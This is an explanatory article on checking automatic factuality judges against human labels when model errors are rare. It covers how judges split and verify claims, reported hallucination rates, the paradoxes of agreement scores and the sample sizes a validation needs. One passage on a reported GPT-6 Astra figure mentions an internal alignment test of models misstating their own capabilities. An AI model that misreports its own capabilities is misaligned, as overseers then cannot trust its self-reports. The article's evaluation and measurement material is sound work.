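# Validating automatic factuality judges against human labels when errors are rare and subtle

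## Factuality judges, human labels and how often models err

A factuality judge is an automatic system that decides whether a text contains factual errors. The text usually comes from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and the judge is usually another language model following written instructions. AI developers use judges to measure how often a model makes statements that are false or unsupported by its sources, usually called "hallucinations".

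People can do the same job, but slowly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) had two postgraduate students pick out and check the claims in ten responses about research papers, which took around ten hours for a little over 120 claims. The full study needed verdicts on up to 1,500 claims for each model in each of three subject areas. At the students' pace, labelling 1,500 claims would take about 125 hours.

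A factuality judge can be wrong, so developers compare its verdicts with human labels before relying on it. This comparison is easy to do badly when errors are rare and hard to see, because a sample of ordinary responses contains very few of the cases the judge is likely to get wrong.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Most judges of long responses first split the response into claims, which are single statements that someone could check separately. They then look for evidence on each claim, give each a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score.

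OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a simple factuality judge. The o3 model takes a response and lists every factual claim relevant to the user's prompt. Another instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the whole response, searches the web, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

Fan and colleagues built a more elaborate judge, because they wanted to test models on court cases, research papers and medical guidelines, where the evidence often sits deep inside a long document. They told the models under test to cite a source for every factual claim. Their judge works as follows:

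1. A language model extracts each claim together with its citation.
2. A second component writes search queries and collects five candidate sources per round. It stops when the evidence looks sufficient, or after five rounds. In each round it typically downloads the full text of up to two web pages and one PDF.
3. The system cuts this material down to the most relevant passages, roughly 1,500 words at most.
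4. A judging model decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. Failure on either point makes the claim a hallucination. If the judging model cannot decide, the claim passes to a model that runs its own web search.

A factuality judge can make errors at every stage. If the extraction step skips a false statement, the published error rate is too low. Weak evidence can also lead to wrong verdicts. An earlier judge, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), searches the web five times per claim but reads only the short snippets that the search engine returns. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

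Splitting a text into claims also removes context. A line of code may call a function defined earlier in the same response, and a web search for that function alone will find nothing. For coding questions, the HalluHard judge therefore reads the whole response. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count "unsure" verdicts as errors or as correct, because the choice changes the measured error rate.

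### Support from a source and truth about the world

A factuality judge checks either whether a given source document supports the text, which is called grounded factuality, or whether the text is true of the world. The two checks can give different answers for the same text.

Suppose a newspaper article says that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. A summary that gives 1931 is grounded in the article but false, while one that gives 1932 is true but not grounded in it. A judge can check groundedness using only the article, but to check truth it has to find other evidence and choose between sources that disagree. If it finds no evidence, the claim may still be true.

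HalluHard falls somewhere between the two, since the judge checks each claim against a source chosen by the model under test. The benchmark therefore reports the rate of unsupported claims, including true claims with wrong citations.

### From claims to responses

A claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are wrong. A response-level rate is the share of whole responses that contain at least one error, and it is usually much higher. If each claim has probability *p* of being wrong, and a response has *n* claims whose errors are independent, then the probability of at least one error in the response is

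1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each claim has a *p* = 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a response with *n* = 20 claims has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one error.

The 18% figure assumes that errors are independent. Suppose 100 responses contain 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. The share of responses with an error is 20% if every error falls in a different response, but only 1% if they all fall in the same one. Real errors do cluster somewhat: Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. So 18% is near the top of the possible range, and the true figure for a given model could be much lower.

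Length also pulls the two levels apart. The Substack writer karozieminski, summarising OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, reports that its single claims were right about 23% more often than those of GPT-5.4, while the chance of an error somewhere in the response improved by only 3%, because the newer model put more facts into each answer. (The 23% cannot be a gain in accuracy on ordinary prompts, where nearly all claims were right already. Either the prompts were hard or the number describes a fall in errors.)

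### Comparing a judge with human labels

A validation measures how well a judge's verdicts match the truth. "The truth" normally means reference labels, the verdicts of people who checked the same items. Every item falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are invented and are for the same 2,000 claims with 20 errors.

| | Human label: error | Human label: no error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
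| Judge flags the claim | 14 | 99 | 113 |
| Judge passes the claim | 6 | 1,881 | 1,887 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Three quantities come straight from the table:

- The error rate is the share of all claims that contain an error, 20 / 2,000 = 1%. Statisticians call it prevalence.
- Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, 14 / 20 = 70%.
- Specificity is the share of error-free claims that the judge passes, 1,881 / 1,980 = 95%.

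Some researchers treat "correct" as the class to detect, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. Their figures need converting before they can be compared with the figures here.

Sensitivity here is calculated from the 20 claims that contain errors, and specificity from the 1,980 that don't. Catching two more errors would have raised the judge's sensitivity from 70% to 80%, while two fewer false alarms would have raised its specificity by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rarer the errors, the fewer claims there are for measuring sensitivity, which developers need to estimate how many errors the judge misses.

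Other common scores, such as precision, balanced accuracy, Cohen's kappa and plain agreement, are calculated from the same four cells. OpenAI reported that its grader and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims, but plain agreement does not determine either sensitivity or specificity. All of these scores also treat the human labels as correct, so a false claim that the labeller missed is counted as true.

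### How often current models err

On ordinary prompts, recent models get few claims wrong. OpenAI tested GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, on three public sets of open-ended prompts that ask for biographies or for detailed accounts of objects and concepts. When the model could browse the web, OpenAI's judge found errors in 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims, less than a fifth of o3's rate.

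OpenAI also ran its models on prompts chosen to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, again with browsing. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last row doesn't seem to fit the formula above. GPT-5 thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, so if 4.5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error, but the table reports 4.8%. Most of the gap is probably because the claim-level column includes minor errors, while the response-level column counts only major ones. Errors clustering in the same responses may explain some of the rest.

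Four months later, error rates were lower still. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports error rates below 1% for the thinking version with browsing in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. The website Aigazine reports that, overall, 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had a major error.

In the same comparison, Aigazine's figures for the older GPT-5 thinking are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. In August, the figures for the same model were 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim rate fell to a quarter of its old value while the response rate rose by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way of splitting claims seems a likelier cause than a change in the model. Splitting the same responses into smaller claims would be enough to lower the claim rate. Rates from different system cards therefore can't be safely compared,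 even for the same model.

In two 2026 cards, OpenAI reports lower error rates for newer models on deliberately difficult prompts, but warns that the absolute rates on such prompts do not describe production traffic. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, covers three prompt sets: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses user-flagged conversations and reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

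A "hallucination rate" of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra has also been in the news. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed the number to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. It is probably not a rate of factual errors, because OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives it for an internal test in the alignment results, and the accompanying text is about models misstating their own capabilities.

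How rare errors are depends on both the model and the prompts. GPT-5 thinking erred on about 1% of claims in open-ended answers with browsing, but without web access it gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions, each followed by further turns of conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 30.2% and GPT-5.2 thinking 38.2%, both with web search. These averages combine three claim-level rates with a response-level rate for coding. The rate for GPT-5.2 thinking is nearly fifty times Aigazine's figure for ordinary traffic, though part of the difference comes from HalluHard's stricter definition of an error.

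A benchmark can also select for errors more directly. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a fully specified reference world, includes a subset limited to test conditions in which at least five models had error rates of 20% or more. On this subset, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 17.8% in its better configuration. High rates are expected on a set built this way and do not conflict with rates near 1% elsewhere.

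### Subtle errors

A subtle error is one that careful readers often miss until someone points it out. In an example from Fan and colleagues' own tests, a model wrote that SimpleQA collects challenging questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, the citation is accurate, and most of the sentence is right. But the detail about time-sensitive knowledge is wrong, because SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time. A reader who looks up the paper and skims the abstract could easily accept the claim.

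An invented reference is much easier to catch, since searching for the title will usually expose it, and letting the model search the web prevents many of these errors. On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose content the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 thinking, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller proportional drop in unsupported content partly to the models' inability to open PDF files they find. With web search, most of the remaining errors in both models could be found only by reading the source.

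## What agreement scores hide when errors are rare

Subtle errors are few as well as hard to see, and many of the scores that researchers use to compare a judge with human labels give a small class of items very little weight. An invented example shows how little. Labellers have checked 1,000 claims and found errors in 20. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives these four counts:

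- true positives (TP), errors the judge flags: 16
- false negatives (FN), errors it passes: 4
- false positives (FP), error-free claims it flags: 49
- true negatives (TN), error-free claims it passes: 931

The table compares this judge with a "judge" that passes every claim without reading it. The last column shows the first judge's results on a different set of 1,000 claims, 500 of which contain errors. It flags 400 of the errors and 25 of the error-free claims.

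| Score | Judge, 20 errors | Pass everything, 20 errors | Judge, 500 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 94.7% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 24.6% | undefined | 94.1% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

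### Raw agreement, precision and F1

Raw agreement, or accuracy, is the share of claims on which the judge and the labels match:

agreement = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

A judge that passes every claim is right about all 980 error-free claims, so its agreement is 3.3 points higher than the working judge's, even though it finds no errors. At a 2% error rate, raw agreement is almost the same as specificity. If the working judge had missed all 20 errors, its agreement would have dropped only from 94.7% to 93.1%.

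Precision is the share of flags that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision here is 16 / 65, so about three in four of the judge's flags are false alarms. On the set with 500 errors, precision is 400 / 425, although the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Precision is higher there only because the set has more errors to catch and fewer error-free claims that can set off a false alarm. To reach even 50% precision at the 2% error rate with the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

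F1 combines precision with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 ignores true negatives, so a judge that passes everything scores zero when errors are the positive class. But F1 still changes with the error rate, from 0.38 to 0.86 in the example, and it depends on which class counts as positive. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both precision and F1 on these grounds. If "correct" is the positive class, the example judge has a precision of 99.6%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 0.97, but passing everything scores higher, with an F1 of 0.99. A high F1 therefore means little unless the reader knows which class is positive. Macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, removes the choice of class but still rises from 0.67 to 0.87 when errors become common.

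### Cohen's kappa and its paradox

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.947. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is how often the judge and the labellers would agree if they flagged claims independently at their own rates, 6.5% for the judge and 2% for the labellers. They would both flag a claim 0.02 × 0.065 = 0.13% of the time and both pass it 0.98 × 0.935 = 91.63% of the time, so *p*ₑ = 0.9176 and κ ≈ 0.36. A judge that passes everything has observed and chance agreement of 0.98, so it gets a kappa of zero despite its high raw agreement, which is a real advantage of kappa.

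With 500 errors, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.75, even though raw agreement is lower. Many readers interpret kappa with Landis and Koch's scale, which labels 0.21–0.40 "fair" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial" (reproduced in the textbook page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*). The example judge can fall in either range, depending on which claims it evaluates.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this behaviour in 1990 as a paradox, since two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two sets of 100 items, in each of which the raters agree on 85 items. Kappa is 0.70 when the two categories are about equally common, but 0.32 when one rater puts 85 items in a category and the other puts 90 in that same category. In a more extreme table, the raters agree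 on 90 items, all in one category, and kappa is −0.05.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher at the same level of agreement when the raters differ about how common a category is. Shankar and Bangdiwala give a pair of tables that both have 60% agreement. Kappa is 0.13 in the table where both raters use "yes" more often than "no", and 0.26 in the table where one rater mostly says "yes" and the other mostly says "no". At the same level of agreement, a factuality judge could therefore get a higher kappa by flagging errors at a very different rate from the labellers, which is undesirable in a validation.

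Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traced the first paradox to the chance correction. If two raters work independently and are each right 95% of the time, both on items that have a trait and on items that lack it, they agree on 90.5% of items however common the trait is. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the items have the trait and only 0.14 when 1% do. Gwet considers this a defect because the raters are equally accurate in both cases.

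Gwet's alternative, AC1, rests on a different idea of chance. Raters know the answer for most items and toss a coin for the rest, and only agreement that involves a coin toss should count as luck. Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the ratings split between the categories. If π is the average of the two raters' rates of flagging, then

AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π).

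When almost all ratings fall in one category, AC1's formula assumes almost no guessing and subtracts very little for chance agreement. AC1 therefore stays high where kappa falls sharply. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, as it would in nearly every factuality validation on ordinary responses.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that kappa should fall when errors are rare. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items, they must agree on at least 80% of them. At that worst possible result, kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is 0.76. To correct for chance, AC1 subtracts 2π(1 − π) from the observed agreement, where π is the proportion of items flagged. Vach and Gerke show that this is the rate at which two independent raters with the same flagging rate would *disagree*, which is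 an odd thing to subtract from agreement. AC1 can be close to 1 even when there is no association between the raters.

Vach and Gerke's argument is more convincing when errors are rare. In the example, AC1 is 0.94 for the working judge and 0.98 for a judge that passes every claim, so selecting by AC1 would favor the useless judge. The coin-toss model also fits subtle errors badly. Gwet assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is correct, but a person or judge who overlooks a subtle error usually passes the claim with confidence.

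Other proposed replacements for kappa also score passing everything above the working judge. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2*p*ₒ − 1, a rescaling of raw agreement, and gives 0.89 for the working judge and 0.96 for passing everything. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the matching totals. It gives 0.94 and 0.98. These measures do correct the problem they were designed for, that kappa looked too low for raters who agreed, but a score that looks too high is a greater risk when validating a factuality judge.

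Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for the positive and negative categories. In the example, positive agreement, which equals F1 for the error class, is 0.38, and negative agreement is 0.97. Reporting both at least shows that nearly all of the agreement is on error-free claims.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, whatever their sizes:

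balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Neither rate in the average depends on the proportion of claims that contain errors, so the example judge scores (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875 on both sets of claims. A judge that passes every claim scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Collot and colleagues argue that developers should choose judges by this score when they want to compare models. If a model's true error rate is *x*, the share of its claims that the judge flags is, on average,

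*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

If two models' true error rates differ by Δ, the rates measured with the judge will differ by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δ. The multiplier is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2. The example judge has a J of 0.75, so it preserves three quarters of any true difference between models. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1.

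However, the simulated models had true error rates anywhere between 1% and 50%, and the advice to choose a judge by balanced accuracy can fail when all the models rarely err. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. On models with error rates near 1%, judge A flags about 15% of all claims and judge B about 8%. Nearly all these flags are false alarms, whose number varies at random from sample to sample. Judge B preserves less of a true difference between models but adds less noise, and its signal-to-noise ratio is about 5% higher. Judge B is therefore, if anything, the better choice for comparing two accurate models, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

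Because balanced accuracy is an average, it also hides whether a judge tends to miss errors or to flag correct claims. The three judges below all have a balanced accuracy of 0.875, and the counts are again for 1,000 claims with 20 errors.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
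| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

The first judge would suit a developer who wants to delete flagged claims automatically. The last might suit a hospital willing to check 215 claims to miss only one error. Real judges differ in this way too. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found two judges with equal balanced accuracy on one dataset but nearly opposite strengths. Collot and colleagues accept this point and advise developers to inspect the four counts and the error rates for each class as well.

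### Scores from curves

Some judges give each claim a score, such as a probability that it contains an error, and the user sets the threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Across all thresholds, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), and the precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. Researchers usually report the area under one of these curves.

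McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put both areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. Use the score *t* of each real error in turn as the threshold, and average over the errors:

area under ROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

area under precision-recall = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of [FPR(*t*) / flagged(*t*)]

FPR(*t*) is the share of error-free claims scoring above *t*, flagged(*t*) is the share of all claims scoring above *t*, and *p* is the error rate. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen error-free claim. The area under the precision-recall curve is the judge's precision averaged over all errors, measured for each error at a threshold just low enough to flag it.

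The example judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so it has one point on the ROC plot, at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.80. The area under straight lines from that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners is 0.875, which equals the judge's balanced accuracy. On the precision-recall curve, the judge catches the first 80% of errors at a precision of 24.6% and reaches the remaining 20% only by flagging everything, at a precision of 2%. The usual step rule weights each precision by its share of the errors, which gives an average of 0.20. With 500 errors, the same calculation gives 0.85.

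*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic methods on 11 human-labelled datasets, uses the area under the ROC curve, which needs no choice of threshold. But this area can be high even when most flags are wrong. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, reports a simulation with a rare positive class in which the area was 0.95 and the average precision 0.32. Average precision is hard to interpret without the error rate, because random guessing gives an average precision equal to that rate. A value of 0.32 is sixteen times the score from guessing if 2% of claims contain errors, but worse than guessing if half do. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that small samples with few positives give an imprecise estimate of the precision-recall curve.

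McDermott and colleagues showed that the precision-recall area is not in general a better score than the ROC area when one class is rare, though this is a common belief in machine learning. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. If a judge ranks an error just below an error-free claim, swapping the two raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. Subtle errors probably tend to rank low because they are hard for the judge to detect, so a developer who worries about missed errors has reason to prefer the ROC area. The precision-recall area makes more sense for a team that can check only the most suspicious claims.

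The precision-recall area can also favour subjects where errors are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of several random changes to the ranking. When they picked by precision-recall area, the ranking improved for the 5% group and got worse for the 1% group. Results were mixed on real datasets, where the groups' rates were closer together. A judge tuned by precision-recall area on both hard medical questions and everyday ones might get better at the medical questions and worse at the everyday ones.

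### Correlation across systems

Another kind of validation compares whole systems. Researchers calculate each system's error rate once from human labels and once from the judge's verdicts, then report the correlation. *TRUE* criticises this practice because the correlation does not show how accurate the judge is on individual texts. When systems rarely err, the correlation is also a poor guide to whether the judge can rank them.

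If two models have true error rates of 1.0% and 0.7%, the example judge will flag 5.75% and 5.53% of their claims on average, a gap of about 0.2 points. With 1,000 claims checked from each model, chance alone moves that gap by about a point in either direction, so the judge ranks the models correctly a little under 60% of the time. Even a perfect judge would rank them correctly only about 75% of the time. The judge may also raise slightly more false alarms on one model's style of writing, and a half-point difference in the false-alarm rate would move the gap twice as much as the true difference in error rates does.

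Adding a much worse system raises the correlation without making the judge any better at telling the best models apart. If one system has an error rate of 13%, the judge will flag nearly 15% of its claims, far more than for the others, and the correlation will be close to 1. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so it can be this high even though the judge still overstates the best models' error rates six- to eightfold. Factuality benchmarks also include few systems. Godbole and Jia counted at most six per dataset in the collection they studied, against 10 to 16 in a comparable study of machine translation, and most pairs of systems were too close to separate using the human labels.

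### Which figures to report together

The four counts should come first, because a reader can calculate every score for yes-or-no verdicts from them. A validation report should also give:

- sensitivity and specificity, each with the number of labelled items behind it and a confidence interval
- the error rate in the labelled sample, and how the researchers chose the items
- the precision to expect at the error rate the judge will meet in use

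Kappa should not be reported alone, but it is still worth including when the report also gives the kappa between two human labellers on the same items, because the error rate is then much the same for both.

Expected precision needs its own calculation because developers often validate judges on samples with many errors. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, warn that non-random sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement, and precision suffers in the same way. If *p* is the error rate in use, then

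precision = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

The example judge's precision falls from 94% when half of all claims contain errors to 64% when 10% do, 25% when 2% do and 14% when 1% do. In the 11 datasets of *TRUE*, between 18% and 90% of the texts are inconsistent with their source, so the judge's precision on them would range from 78% to 99%. On the output of a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong, six of every seven flags would be false alarms.

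The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the validation sample. When errors are rare, precision depends heavily on specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and an error rate of 1%, raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 increases precision from 14% to 45%. In a validation sample with 100 error-free claims, that same change in specificity reduces false alarms from five to one.

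## How many labels a validation needs

The example judge's sensitivity of 80% is based on only 20 errors, of which it caught 16. On a different 20 errors, it could easily have caught 14 or 18.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share *s* observed among *n* items, the Wilson interval is

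[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 of 20 errors it runs from 58% to 92%, so the judge may miss as few as one error in twelve or as many as two in five. For specificity, where the judge passed 931 of 980 error-free claims, the interval runs only from 93.5% to 96.2%.

The sensitivity calculation uses only the claims that labellers marked as errors, not all 1,000 labelled claims. If labellers checked another 5,000 claims and found no errors, the interval for specificity would narrow, but the interval for sensitivity would not change.

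A judge can also catch all 20 errors in a validation set and still miss a substantial share of errors in general. If it misses a share *m* of errors, it will catch all of *n* errors with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. For 20 errors, *m* is 14%, so a judge that misses about one error in seven would get a perfect score roughly one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the judge would have to catch 59 errors out of 59, and to rule out 1%, 299 out of 299.

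### Why the usual interval fails on small counts

The textbook interval for a share is simpler than Wilson's:

*s* ± 1.96 √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

The standard confidence interval for the share of errors a judge catches relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples nearly follow a normal distribution. With 20 errors, this approximation can fail visibly. If the judge catches all 20, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it misses one, two or three, the interval extends above 100%.

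The interval can also be too narrow without looking wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a judge with a true sensitivity of 90%, tested on 20 errors, the interval contains the true sensitivity about 88% of the time. Most of the failures come from the 12% of such samples in which the judge catches every error, because the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%.

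Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every sensitivity as equally likely also runs from 58% to 92% for 16 of 20. F1 is not a simple average, and they found that bootstrap intervals for it, which come from resampling the data many times, were also too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian calculation from the four counts instead.

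The paper's full title warns against the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". For sensitivity, only the errors count as datapoints, so at a 2% error rate even a validation set of 5,000 claims has about 100.

### Labels needed from a random sample

The number of labels can be worked out in advance with a formula from medical testing. Buderer (1996), in *Incorporating the Prevalence of Disease into the Sample Size Calculation*, took account of how common a disease is when planning a study of a diagnostic test. The calculation has two steps:

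errors needed = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *L*²

claims needed = errors needed / *p*

*S* is the sensitivity the researchers expect, *L* is the half-width of the interval they want, and *p* is the error rate. For an expected sensitivity of 80% and a half-width of 10 points, the first step gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62 errors. Reducing the half-width to 5 points quadruples the requirement to 246 errors. For specificity, the calculation uses error-free claims and divides by 1 − *p*.

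| Error rate | Sensitivity of 80%, ±10 points | Sensitivity of 80%, ±5 points | Specificity of 95%, ±1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 620 claims | 2,460 claims | 2,028 claims |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 | 1,863 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 | 1,844 |
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 246,000 | 1,827 |

At a 1% error rate, measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes less than a third as many labels as measuring sensitivity to within ten points. At the pace of the students who checked claims for HalluHard, labeling 3,100 claims would take about 260 hours, and labeling 12,300 would take more than 1,000 hours.

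Medical studies often need fewer subjects because the condition they test for is common. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* used Buderer's method to calculate a minimum of 192 participants, because the researchers expected a quarter of them to have scabies. At a prevalence of 2%, the same calculation would have given 2,400.

The formula requires a guess at the sensitivity, which the validation is meant to measure. The cautious guess is 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. This raises the requirement for a 10-point half-width from 62 errors to 97. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* tabulates requirements on this assumption. At a prevalence of 5%, a five-point half-width requires 8,040 subjects for a sensitivity of 50%, but only 99 for a specificity of 95%.

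Chance also affects how many errors turn up. A random sample of 3,100 claims at a 2% error rate contains 62 errors on average, so nearly half of such samples will contain fewer. A developer needs about 3,800 claims for a 95% chance of getting at least 62 errors. Labellers could instead continue until they have found 62, if the budget allows for labelling more claims than expected.

Researchers rarely report such calculations. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) cites a survey in which only one of 40 diagnostic studies from five leading ophthalmology journals reported calculating its sample size in advance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) notes that researchers who validate language-model judges do not usually justify their sample sizes either.

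Developers can also go wrong by applying general evaluation advice to sensitivity. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. That advice concerns corrected averages, such as a model's mean score, for which every label is informative. At a 2% error rate, 30 random claims have a 55% chance of containing no errors.

Some types of factual error are rarer than others, and a developer who wants a judge's sensitivity for one type needs enough errors of that type. A sample size based on the average error rate may not provide enough of the rare ones. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a similar case, the validation of a test for many respiratory infections at once. With an average prevalence of 10%, an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points,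 Buderer's method gives a sample size of 1,383 participants. But some of the infections were much rarer than 10%, so the protocol allowed for stored samples and samples made in the laboratory.

### Comparing two judges

Developers often want to know whether a new judge is better than the old one. They can get more out of the same labels by running both judges on the same claims. Errors that both judges catch, or that both miss, do not help to separate the two, so McNemar's test uses only the errors on which they disagree. If the new judge alone catches *b* errors and the old judge alone catches *c*, the test statistic is

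(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When *b* + *c* is small, an exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the judges were equally good, with each disagreement equally likely to favor either one.

Twenty errors are too few for this test to show that any judge is better than the example judge, which misses four of them. Even a perfect judge would catch only those four in addition, giving *b* = 4 and *c* = 0. The *p*-value would then be 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. A significant result requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. A developer who finds "no significant difference" on a set this small has learned almost nothing about whether the judges are equally good.

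The sample size depends on how often the judges disagree as well as on the difference between them. If they disagree on a share *d* of the errors and their sensitivities differ by δ, then for an 80% chance of a significant result

errors needed = [1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − δ²)]² / δ².

Suppose the old judge has a sensitivity of 80% and the new one 90%, and that the new judge alone catches 13% of errors while the old judge alone catches 3%. Then *d* = 0.16 and δ = 0.10, and the formula gives 124 errors, or 6,200 randomly sampled claims at a 2% error rate. Testing each judge on a separate set would take 199 errors per set, or 398 in all. If the difference is only 5 points and the judges disagree on 10% of errors, testing both on the same set requires 312 errors, or 15,600 claims.

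Pairing saves labels only when the judges tend to miss the same errors, which is likely if some errors are hard for any judge. If the two judges' misses were independent, they would disagree on 26% of the errors and the test would need 202 errors, about as many as each of the separate sets.

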